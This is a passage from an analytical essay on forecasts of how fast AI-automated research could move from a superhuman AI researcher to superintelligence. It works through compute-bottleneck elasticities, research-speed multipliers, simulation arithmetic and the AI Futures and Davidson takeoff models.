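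They did not show the calculation, but the formula can give a similar answer. Better software supplies more AI labor, which improves the software further. This loop accelerates only while r (the returns to research) times the current weight of labor exceeds 1. As labor becomes plentiful, its weight falls. If r is 3, the elasticity is 0.71 and labor's starting weight is one half, the acceleration ends once AI labor has grown 5.7-fold. A company with SARs would have passed that point before the transition began. Its research would go about five times as fast as with humans, and better AIs would hardly raise that figure.

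Erdil and Barnett offered two more reasons to expect a bottleneck. First, among the kinds of software that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. This is what one would expect if progress depended on experiments, though it may be a coincidence. Second, programmers have spent decades automating parts of research, with software libraries and more recently AI coding tools, and science has not sped up dramatically. Epoch AI admits that all of this evidence is weak and that it knows of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

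Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. He wrote that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling at 2 to 100 times the current pace. He gave several reasons to expect AI research to be at the high end of that range or above it.

The economists' data cover only small changes. The ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two in a typical study, but an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The studies also compare more workers with fewer, not faster or smarter workers with ordinary ones. Over longer periods, the estimates tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory may need years to reorganize, but Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganize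 a research program in days or weeks.

Davidson also questions whether a fixed supply of chips means a fixed supply of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on AIs of a given ability. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that their number stays the same. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet progress has not slowed. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite fit his description. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the stock of AI chips recently grew about 3.3-fold a year. Davidson's reply is a good argument against the claim that progress needs a constant number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about a company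 whose chip supply has stopped growing, because no leading company's did in those ten years.

Probably Davidson's most important reason is that some routes to better AI need no compute-intensive experiments, so a company could concentrate on the kind of research that needs the fewest chips. He also finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would fail to speed up progress even tenfold, since they could shrink experiments, stop them early, design better ones and optimize every part of the software. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

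This should not count as independent support for the multiplier of 25, because Davidson bases his views about the highest possible speed on the same sort of brainstorming that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, and he refers readers to their then-forthcoming forecast for more detail. If they overestimated what abundant labor can do with scarce chips, he probably did too.

Forethought also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That is true for whether an explosion would start, but the choice greatly affects how long the transition takes, because 900 times the labor speeds up progress 10-fold at −0.2 and 30-fold at 0. Davidson's overall conclusion was cautious, giving a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year despite the bottlenecks.

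### What researchers have learned since

No study published by autumn 2026 had settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI takes over research tasks, leaves out experimental compute, which it acknowledges could be a strong complement to labor.

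Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and with more research they might extrapolate further. But some ideas that look good in a small model are useless in a large one, and others show their value only in a large one. Josephson (2025) reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. Similarly, in experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. If most valuable ideas are like the Transformer, even a SAR with good research taste may need big experiments to recognize them.

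*TasteVal* provides more direct evidence by testing how AIs do research with a limited supply of chips. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth version, the model had to keep thinking after it launched an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or received the result. When the model thought more, it got more out of the same experimental compute, and it also read much more widely in the research literature. So thinking can replace some experiments, at least in small tasks that run on a single chip. The elasticity is therefore probably not zero, but these results do not show how quickly the gains would shrink if the AI thought 900 times as much.

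*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a small test in which an AI agent that wrote research papers got faster chips for eight of its projects. An automated reviewer's average score for the papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent designed its experiments too badly for faster chips to help. A SAR would not have that weakness, so the shortage of chips would presumably limit it much sooner.

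How companies divide their chips is also informative, because AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would have no good reason to make this change if experiments were the only thing limiting its progress. But OpenAI did not publish the share itself, and if it started out tiny, nearly all the chips may still be available for experiments.

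### Which multiplier a forecaster should use

Each of these views implies a different multiplier for a SAR. The table below starts from the speed-ups for 900 times the labor, with compute weighted at between half and two thirds. It then multiplies them by 1.25, the product of Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustments for better staff (2.5) and lost diversity (0.5).

| View | Elasticity | SAR multiplier |
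|---|---|---|
| Progress needs near-frontier experiments (Whitfill and Wu's second estimate) | about 0 | about 1 |
| AI research is like manufacturing (Epoch AI) | 0.7 | 3 to 6 |
| Bottlenecks are mild (Forethought) | 0.83 to 1 | 5 to 38 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | not stated | 25 (8 to 139) |
| Labor replaces chips easily (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 2.58 | 200 to 370 |

The two extremes are hard to believe. A multiplier of about 1 would mean that 1.5 million top researchers achieve hardly more than the existing staff of 1,700. A multiplier of 200 or more is several times what the most optimistic of the five researchers interviewed in 2024 expected. That leaves a range of roughly 3 to 38, and 25 is toward the top. A forecaster with no strong opinion about the elasticity would do better to center the estimate between 10 and 15, and should take seriously the possibility that the multiplier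 is 5 or less.

The multiplier of 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) depends even more on this question. It is the 25 multiplied by 10 for better research taste. Multiplying is right if better taste makes every experiment more valuable, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argued against Amdahl's law. If better taste is only equivalent to having ten times as many researchers, the same shortage of chips limits its effect. With ρ at −0.2 and compute at half the weight, it would raise the speed-up from 10 to only 15. Taste surely makes experiments more valuable to some extent, by definition, so the true effect is probably in between.

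The most direct way to find out whether compute limits the speed-up would be to vary the inputs on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give their teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute and compare the results. To save money, the companies could vary AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

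The cheapest option would reveal little about the elasticity. If compute has half the weight, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41% when the elasticity is 1 and by 38% when it is 0.71, a difference too small for any manager to estimate accurately. The managers' answers would still help to establish how much weight compute has at present, but only a much larger change can distinguish between the views in the table. With 100 times the labor and the same chips, progress would go 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, 6 times at 0.83 and 4 times at 0.71.

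A company could test how much a shortage of chips limits research by giving some teams 100 times as much AI labor as others, an increase it could not achieve by hiring people. The AIs would have to be good at both choosing and running experiments, or the test would measure their lack of skill instead of the effect of the chip shortage. The company would also have to check whether the best ideas from the test still worked in a large model. Ho and Whitfill point out that this check may require a training run as big as the largest ones, which only a few companies can afford.

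## Turning human-only years into calendar time

If human researchers need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and AI makes research 25 times as fast, the company needs 19 / 25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate four months because they expect the AIs to improve along the way, until research goes 250 times as fast as it would with humans alone. The last of the 19 years therefore take far less calendar time than the first. A simulation adds up the time and shows how uncertainty about the 19 years affects the answer.

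### The simulation step by step

The multiplier rises exponentially, which means that each equal share of the gap raises it by the same percentage. Halfway from SAR to SIAR it has reached 79, because going from 25 to 79 and from 79 to 250 are both increases of about 3.2 times. With steps of one day, the procedure looks like this:

1. Draw a value for X, the human-only years from the automated median researcher to the SAR. Its distribution has a median of 5 years and an 80% interval of 1 to 25.
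2. Convert X into the human-only years from SAR to SIAR. An X of 5 gives 19 years, or about 6,900 days of human research.
3. Set the multiplier to 25. On the first day, the company gets through 25 days' worth of human research, which is 0.36% of the gap.
4. Raise the multiplier by 0.36% of the distance from 25 to 250, measured in logarithms. It is now 25.2, so the second day is worth 25.2 days of human research.
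5. Carry on until the company has done all 6,900 days' worth, and count the calendar days. There are about 108.
6. Start again with a new value for X. After many repetitions, sort the results. The one in the middle is the median, and the 80% interval leaves out the shortest tenth and the longest tenth.

For an X of 5, the calendar time is very unevenly spread over the gap:

| Part of the gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time |
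|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.75 years | 25 to 44 | 53 days |
| Second quarter | 4.75 years | 44 to 79 | 30 days |
| Third quarter | 4.75 years | 79 to 141 | 17 days |
| Last quarter | 4.75 years | 141 to 250 | 9 days |

The first half of the research takes three quarters of the time, because the AIs doing it are only slightly better than the ones the company started with.

### The formula behind it

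For a single value of X, nobody needs to run the loop. Each small share of the gap takes that share of the human-only time, divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up all the shares gives an exact formula. If H is the human-only time, a is the multiplier at the start and b is the multiplier at the end:

calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

With 19 years and multipliers of 25 and 250, this is:

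19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.303 = 0.30 years

That is the median Kokotajlo and Lifland published. A multiplier that rises from 25 to 250 in this way has the same effect as a constant multiplier of 64, so one can divide the human-only years by 64.

The formula also reproduces the published calendar times for the neighboring steps of their forecast. From the superhuman coder to the SAR, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, which is equivalent to a constant 10, so the median human-only time of a little over 3 years becomes 0.3 years. From the SIAR to artificial superintelligence, the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000, and their estimate of 95 human-only years becomes 0.16 years.

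### How the multiplier rises

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they interpolated the multiplier "over time", which could mean that it rises steadily with the calendar instead of with research progress. But the transition would then take only 0.19 years, not the published 0.3, so the multiplier probably rises with research progress. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive, also makes the multiplier depend on AI progress, which it measures in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

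In December 2025 they disclosed a mistake in that forecast's code. They had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, since a multiplier of 1 means no help from AI. For a multiplier that rose from 1.1 to 8.5, the value at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code would have given 3.06. The mistake exaggerated the help that early AIs would give and shifted the median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months.

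The same mistake would be harmless in the transition from SAR to SIAR, which takes 0.30 years either way. Subtracting 1 reduces a multiplier of 1.1 to 0.1, but it only reduces a multiplier of 25 to 24.

The simulation also treats the growing difficulty of research inconsistently. The 19 years come from a rule under which each improvement requires more work than the last, but in the simulation every year of human research raises the multiplier by the same percentage. If the multiplier instead followed the research stock, it would rise faster at the beginning and the transition would take 0.25 years. Each doubling of the multiplier would then take 64% as long as the one before, close to the 66% that *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* gives for the 2025 forecast. The inconsistency adds only about three weeks to the median transition time.

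A more serious simplification is the assumption that discoveries speed up research immediately. In practice, a better training method doesn't help with research until the company has used it to train a better AI. The delay matters because most of the time saved, compared with the simple division at the start, comes from using better AIs early.

| When the company upgrades its AI researchers | Calendar time |
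|---|---|
| Continuously, as in the simulation | 0.30 years |
| Three times, after each quarter of the research | 0.39 years |
| Once, after half of the research | 0.50 years |
| Not until it has a SIAR | 0.76 years |

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the company mostly keeps training the models it already has, so it upgrades them often. But if each upgrade required one of the largest training runs, there would hardly be time for more than one upgrade, and the transition would take six months instead of four.

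### How the answer depends on the inputs

The formula makes it easy to try other inputs, including the alternatives that came up when estimating the human-only years and the multipliers.

| Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years |
| 13 (months converted correctly into human-only years) | 25 to 250 | 0.20 years |
| 60 (X is 10 instead of 5) | 25 to 250 | 0.94 years |
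| 89 (returns to research, r, of 2) | 25 to 250 | 1.4 years |
| 520 (r of 1.2) | 25 to 250 | 8.1 years |
| 19 | 25 throughout | 0.76 years |
| 19 | 10 to 100 | 0.74 years |
| 19 | 5 to 10 | 2.7 years |
| 60 | 5 to 10 | 8.7 years |

Calendar time is proportional to the human-only time, so if the estimate of human-only years is off by some factor, the calendar time is off by the same factor. The starting multiplier matters more than the final one. Halving the starting multiplier to 12.5, while leaving the final one at 250, lengthens the transition from 0.30 to 0.48 years. Halving the final multiplier to 125 instead lengthens it only to 0.38. Even a SIAR that made research 2,500 times as fast would shorten the transition only to 0.16 years, because the company doesn't have a SIAR until the transition is over.

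The forecast depends mostly on how much a SAR speeds up research on its first day, so it matters less that nobody knows what a multiplier of 250 would mean in practice. If the first-day multiplier is between 10 and 15, as the evidence on computing power suggests, and it still grows tenfold, the transition takes six to nine months.

The rows in which the multiplier goes from 5 to 10 describe a company that is short of chips throughout. The multiplier for its SAR is a fifth of what Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, and its SIAR makes research only twice as fast as the SAR does. The company would take almost three years to do the same 19 years of research. If discoveries also get harder faster, so that the human-only time is 60 years, the transition would take most of a decade, and neither that assumption nor the chip shortage is extreme.

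### The published interval

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the calendar time an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years. The lower end matches 2.3 human-only years divided by 64, which is 0.036 years, or about two weeks. The upper end should correspond to 380 human-only years, but 380 / 64 is 5.9 years, about a tenth of the published figure.

The 56 years is also inconsistent with their own summary, which gives a range of May 2027 to 2034 for the date of the SIAR, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027. If the step from SAR to SIAR had a one in ten chance of taking more than 56 years, that range would have to extend past 2080. With 5.9 years instead, it would end at about 2034.

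The simplest explanation is a misplaced decimal point, with 56 written for 5.6. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the forecast's write-up gives no other reason for the number. The correct interval is probably 0.04 to about 6 years.

The interval also hides how the probability is spread. Applying the formula to the distribution for X gives roughly these chances:

| Time from SAR to SIAR | Probability |
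|---|---|
| Less than a month | 24% |
| One month to one year | 48% |
| One to five years | 17% |
| More than five years | 11% |

The forecast implies about the same probability for a transition of less than a month as for one of more than a year, so "about four months" is a poor summary of it. The very short transitions, where training delays matter most, are the hardest to believe because a company would have to turn discoveries into better AIs within days.

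### What the simulation left out

Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the multipliers as certain and assumed that computing power would not grow. They say they didn't have time to fix these omissions.

Treating the multipliers as certain makes the interval slightly too narrow. Suppose the starting multiplier is as uncertain as in their step-by-step estimate, which had a 90% interval of 8 to 139, and the final multiplier is always ten times as high. If the multipliers are independent of the human-only time, the interval for the calendar time widens from 0.04 to 6 years to about 0.03 to 7 years. The human-only time is already so uncertain that adding another uncertain number changes little. The median stays the same unless 25 is too high or too low.

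However, the multipliers and the human-only time are probably correlated. If progress depends on large experiments, human researchers with a fixed stock of chips will need longer, and AI researchers will speed them up less. In the extreme case, where the longest human-only times always go with the lowest multipliers, the upper end of the interval would be about 18 years. A better simulation would therefore draw the two together instead of separately.

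Leaving out the growth in computing power makes the transition look longer than it would be. The effect is small for short transitions, because a company can't add many chips in four months, but large for long ones. Suppose the company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has recently, and, following Redwood Research's rule of thumb, the pace of research is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.45. The median then falls only from 0.30 to 0.28 years, but the upper end of the interval falls from 5.9 to 2.7 years. This counts only the additional experiments, and larger training runs would shorten the long transitions further.

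The AI Futures Project found something similar when it added growing computing power to its next model. The results in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* were less "binary", with fewer very fast and very slow transitions. Growing computing power can explain the drop in slow transitions, but the group attributes the lower chance of a fast one mainly to a new way of estimating whether AI progress would feed on itself.

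The two omissions thus partly cancel out at the slow end, and neither changes the median much. Errors in the 19-year figure or the multiplier of 25, or a delay in putting better AIs to work, would change it far more.

### FutureSearch's estimate

The three forecasters from FutureSearch estimated the calendar time as well as the human-only time. Their combined forecasts differ from Kokotajlo and Lifland's in a revealing way:

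| | Human-only time | Calendar time | Human-only time divided by calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, median | 19 years | 0.3 years | 64 |
| FutureSearch, median | 11.5 years | 1 year | 11.5 |
| FutureSearch, fast end | 1.75 years | 0.1 years | 17.5 |
| FutureSearch, slow end | 27 years | 2.1 years | 13 |

Compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland, the FutureSearch forecasters thought the transition required less research but would take three times as long. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers make research 64 times as fast on average (calculated from the formula, before rounding), which would have turned the forecasters' 11.5 human-only years into about two months. The forecasters' own answers imply that AI would make research only about 12 times as fast on average, which corresponds to a multiplier that starts at about 4.5 and ends at about 45. Dividing one group median by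 another is crude, but the ratio is similar at both ends of their range, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

So the two groups disagree mainly about the multiplier, although their human-only estimates also differ. This is the same disagreement economists have about whether labor can make up for a shortage of chips.

Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, explain why FutureSearch expected slower progress throughout the *AI 2027* forecast. They argue that real-world experiments, unlike games of chess, can take weeks, months or years to produce results. They also think that programmers and researchers need to know a lot about their organization and colleagues, human or AI, to make good decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for such obstacles, but FutureSearch thought they might not have allowed enough.

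Schwarz and colleagues' other reasons concern companies and governments rather than how fast AIs can do research. They doubted that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for its own use, since OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue than about transforming the world. They also expected governments to intervene if the process took longer than in the scenario. The first argument looks weaker now that OpenAI has greatly increased the share of its research computing power that runs AI coders.

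If these considerations influenced the estimate of one year, it is not fully comparable with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, which assumes no deliberate slowdown. A forecaster who includes regulation and competing priorities should give a longer time, even if they agree completely with Kokotajlo and Lifland about the research. The published numbers don't show how much of the difference between the estimates comes from this.

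The FutureSearch range is also much narrower. Its median is higher, but its upper end is 2.1 years, compared with about 6 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. People who estimate a range directly, as the three forecasters did, often make it too narrow. An upper end of about two years leaves little time for delays caused by a missing idea or a serious chip shortage.

Asking more people might not help much. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* points out that most AI experts do not seem to have thought deeply about such forecasts, and that their answers depend heavily on the question. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on how the question defined it. Given that 69-year gap, it would be unwise to rely on a similar survey to distinguish a four-month transition from a one-year transition.

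### What a simulation can add

A simulation is useful when people can estimate the parts of a process better than the whole but can't combine those estimates in their heads. For example, the median times for the three steps from the superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation has a median of about 13 months for the three steps together, from March 2027 to April 2028.

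Adding up best guesses for the three steps will usually give too low a total, because the times are skewed. A step can't take less than zero time, but it can take many times longer than its median. With three steps, there is a good chance that at least one is slow, and a single slow step can easily take longer than the other two combined. The times are also related: if the first step takes long, the later ones probably will too. A simulation can account for both the skew and this relationship.

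Writing down a model also lets other people find mistakes in it, such as an upper bound that is off by a factor of ten or a few months converted into years at the wrong rate. They couldn't find such mistakes in someone's feeling that the transition would take four months. In *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo similarly describe modeling as a way to weigh many considerations openly instead of in one's head. They also learned from modeling which assumptions mattered. Better modeling of how AI speeds up research changed their forecast for full automation of coding more than all the new evidence since April 2025 did.

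But the simulation adds no information to its inputs. The 0.30 years is calculated from the 19 years and the two multipliers, and running the loop more times would not make any of those three more accurate. It would only reduce the random error in the result, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the inputs. Kokotajlo chose some of the inputs and Lifland chose others, so the full set is not their joint view. They did not have time to estimate each input independently, and they say the overall forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

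One critic of the companion forecast objected that a model with many parameters and little data can produce almost any date, and that adding complexity without evidence makes it worse. Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded several errors in the forecast. They replied that they would have liked more evidence too, but that a forecast has to include the factors that matter even if nobody has measured them. They invited others to build a better forecast.

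The objection was to the forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive, and there the forecasters could at least test their curves against past progress. No such record exists for the transition from SAR to SIAR, so the objection applies with more force. The reply is also stronger here, because a simpler model would not avoid the problem. Skipping the simulation and dividing 19 years by 25 still relies on the same two guesses, and adds a third, that the AIs won't improve until the end.

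Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that forecasts in this field would inevitably depend on intuition until most people agreed that some trend could be extrapolated. He was talking about the arrival of automated coding, for which METR's measurements come closest to such a trend. Kokotajlo had been even more skeptical about forecasts of what comes afterwards. He wrote in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* that he trusted the group's new model less for the speed of the transition than for its start date, and that disputes about how to model the transition mattered more, for the time being, than better parameter values.

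## Models that simulate the whole process instead of separate jumps

The April 2025 forecast needs a separate guess, for each gap between milestones, of how many years humans would take to cross it without AI help. The alternative is to simulate a company's research as one continuous process. Experiments improve the software, better software makes better AI researchers, and a milestone is reached when the simulated AIs have the required skill. One assumption about how fast research gets harder covers the whole period, and the simulated company can buy chips along the way.

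Tom Davidson built a simulation of this kind in 2023. The AI Futures Project switched to the method in December 2025 with its AI Futures Model, which is the most detailed of the group and the only one that tracks research taste separately.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The model uses the same equations from beginning to end. The stages differ in which part of research the AIs are taking over.

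In the first stage, AIs learn to do all the coding, and the stage ends with the automated coder. The December version estimates how capable that AI must be by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure how long a coding task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AIs usually fail at it. The forecasters guess what time horizon would be enough and convert it into effective compute. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AIs can do rises along an S-shaped curve, which levels off slightly above 100% so that AIs eventually do every task. Until then, the tasks left to humans slow the rest, because coding tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another.

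The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Faster coding helps less and less because chips are limited. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even infinite coding labor would make research only about 15 times as fast in the model, so further gains have to come from better research taste. The simulated company replaces each researcher as soon as the AIs have better taste than that researcher, and its taste is the average across whoever remains. This average barely moves while the AIs are replacing the weakest people, then climbs quickly once everyone relies on the AIs' judgment.

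After the SAR, no humans are left to replace. Better taste improves the software, which in turn improves taste. In some simulations, this feedback takes the company from a SAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in months. In others, it dies out, and the company needs more chips to reach ASI.

### From effective compute to better software

At every step the simulation works out five quantities:

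1. Effective compute is the computing power for training multiplied by software efficiency, S.
2. Research taste, T, depends on effective compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the AI by a fixed number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of its experiments by the same factor. In Lifland's December settings, the best human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median and has 3.7 times the taste.
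3. Experiment throughput, X, is the amount of experimentation the company can do. It comes from the production function that economists use in the dispute over computing power, with an elasticity of about 0.87 between chips and coding labor.
4. Research effort is the product of the two, R = T × X.
5. Software efficiency then grows at the rate dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β).

The exponent β accounts for most of the diminishing returns. Dividing the last equation by S gives the percentage growth of software, R / S^β. The better the software already is, the more effort the next 1% takes. If β were zero, constant effort would bring the same percentage gain every year.

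Throughput also has diminishing returns. Quadrupling the number of coders only doubles their effective contribution, because people working in parallel are less useful than one person working faster. Having ten times as many chips multiplies their effective contribution by about 4.5. Taste doesn't have these diminishing returns until it approaches an upper limit, which is one reason Lifland thinks a very fast intelligence explosion would come mostly from taste.

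It is also the part of the model with the least evidence behind it. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is more than 9 standard deviations above the median, so in Lifland's settings its taste is worth 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51 times the median researcher's. A survey with 12 responses suggests that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as across the whole range, but this supports the rule only for humans. The model also treats taste as a general skill that increases automatically with effective compute, whereas a researcher's taste comes partly from seeing how earlier experiments turned out. That knowledge may become outdated as research moves on to new kinds of AI, and the AIs would then need more experiments to update it.

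### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Once AIs do all the research, the speed of the loop depends on β and on Lifland's parameter m, which measures how much the AIs' taste improves as software does. His median settings in December 2025 were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. With these values, a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes the AIs' taste 1.8 times as good (10^0.248), but the next tenfold gain requires 2.1 times as much research effort (10^0.315), so it takes about 17% longer than the previous one.

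The AI Futures Project expresses the same thing per doubling of the research speed-up. Each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 1.2 with these settings. If m were larger than β, each doubling would take less time than the last. The group calls that a taste-only singularity, because it needs no additional chips and no better coding. (The ratio m/β corresponds to r, the returns to research, and is about 0.8 here.)

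Lifland is very unsure of both numbers. A taste-only singularity occurs in 38% of his simulations, and in the other 62% the loop fades when taste is the only thing improving. Only 17% of the simulations accelerate at least as strongly as the April 2025 forecast did.

Progress can still be fast even if the feedback loop weakens over time. If the SAR makes research many times as fast on its first day, the company can make a lot of progress before the slowdown matters, and it keeps getting new chips. Many of the simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach ASI quickly.

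The group's members disagree about how quickly taste improves. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives their settings for the "taste slope", which determines how many standard deviations an AI gains as effective compute grows. Putting these into the formula, and leaving everything else at Lifland's December medians, gives the following results:

| Settings | Taste slope | Best researcher relative to median | Improvement in taste when software becomes 10 times as efficient | Each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
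|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.8 times | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.9 times | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 2.3 times | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 times | 11% shorter |

So in Lifland's median case the loop fades, while with Kokotajlo's and Halstead's taste settings it speeds up. If Kokotajlo and Halstead agree with Lifland about β, they should put the chance of fading at somewhat under one half. All four cases are close to the dividing line, however, so a modest error in m or β would move any of them across it.

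### What the model implies for the length of the transition

The odds that the AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 are for a longer stretch than the one from SAR to SIAR. They start at the automated coder and end at ASI:

| From automated coder to ASI | Less than 1 year | Less than 3 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's settings | 26% | 43% | 5 years |
| Lifland's own view | 30% | 60% | 2 years |

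Lifland expects a faster transition than his model produces because the model leaves out AIs that design better chips, run chip factories and automate the wider economy. These take longer to have an effect than better software does, but a transition of several years would leave time for them. He also thinks a company with unlimited labor would shift to research that needs fewer chips. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median date for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was a year and a half earlier, which puts his two medians about three years closer together than the model's.

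Kokotajlo's own median estimate for the time from automated coder to ASI was a year and a half. He too moved some probability from slow transitions to fast ones. He also questioned the model's tendency to pair an early automated coder with a fast transition. A late one might lead to a very fast transition, because companies will have accumulated far more chips by then and the first methods that work may be wasteful and easy to improve.

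The median time between two milestones can differ greatly from the gap between their median dates. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for the automated coder and TED-AI were three years apart, while his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because, again, the times are skewed. He gives a one in five chance that the whole stretch to ASI takes more than about 10 years.

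The equations also permit a rough estimate for the step from SAR to SIAR alone. Suppose that the company's chips stay fixed and that taste is the only thing improving. Suppose also that human researchers would be making software 10 times as efficient each year when the SAR arrives, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for recent progress, and that the SAR makes research 10 times as fast at first. The results depend heavily on whose taste settings one uses:

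| From SAR to SIAR | Lifland, December 2025 | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary gain in software efficiency | 38,000-fold | 1,600-fold |
| Human-only time | 37 years | 13 years |
| Calendar time with AI researchers | 8 months | 3 months |

All four times roughly double if human researchers would only triple efficiency each year. The estimates leave out growth in chips, which would shorten the transition, and the time needed to train new AIs, which would lengthen it. They are also much shorter than the model's five years from automated coder to ASI, but that period includes the time to reach SAR and the step beyond SIAR. The model may also have the SAR start more slowly than this example does.

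Nobody guessed the human-only times directly, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's old figure of 19 years falls between them even though the new returns to research are much lower. With an r of 0.8, the old formula would have given thousands of years. It assumed a research stock of 15 years by the time of the SAR, but software that improves tenfold a year with a β of 0.315 implies a stock worth only about 1.4 years of work at the current rate. Starting from such a small stock, the researchers can multiply it many times over in a few decades.

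### Why the new model is slower than the old one

In the new model's median case, the feedback loop weakens over time, whereas in the April 2025 forecast it sped up. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to its new way of estimating how quickly AIs improve at research taste, which is based on how quickly they moved through the range of human ability in other fields. The ratio between the best and median researchers hardly changed, and the group considers its new estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find fairly aggressive in favor of faster progress, so neither can explain the slowdown.

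With Lifland's settings, the new model still gives a 38% chance that the time from superhuman coder to ASI is no longer than the old median of about a year. In 35% of the simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the loop accelerates more than in the old forecast's median case, because settings that make AI help more before that milestone tend to make it help more afterwards.

In August 2026 the group added the time needed to train new AIs, which both the old and the new model had left out. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this makes the transition somewhat slower and very fast transitions less likely. Brendan Halstead suspected that there were other such delays nobody had thought of, so he gave a quarter of his simulations a minimum of six months from automated coder to TED-AI. To allow for automated chip production, he also set a maximum for this interval, chosen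 at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. These limits are cruder than the equations, but they address real gaps in them. A forecast of three or eight months from SAR to SIAR depends a lot on delays that the equations leave out.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates the length of an earlier transition, from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He takes how far apart the two are in the effective compute needed to train them, and divides it by how fast effective compute grows. His best guess is that the second AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. The growth rate combines growth in software efficiency, computing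 power per dollar and spending on the largest training run.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Distance divided by average speed, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, still with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The feedback loop cuts the time by more than half, as the second and third rows show. The median is lower still because some simulations have a small distance to cover, and in some of them AI takes over research before it can do 20% of the tasks in the rest of the economy. The simulated time is less than 0.8 years in one simulation in ten and more than 12.5 years in another one in ten.

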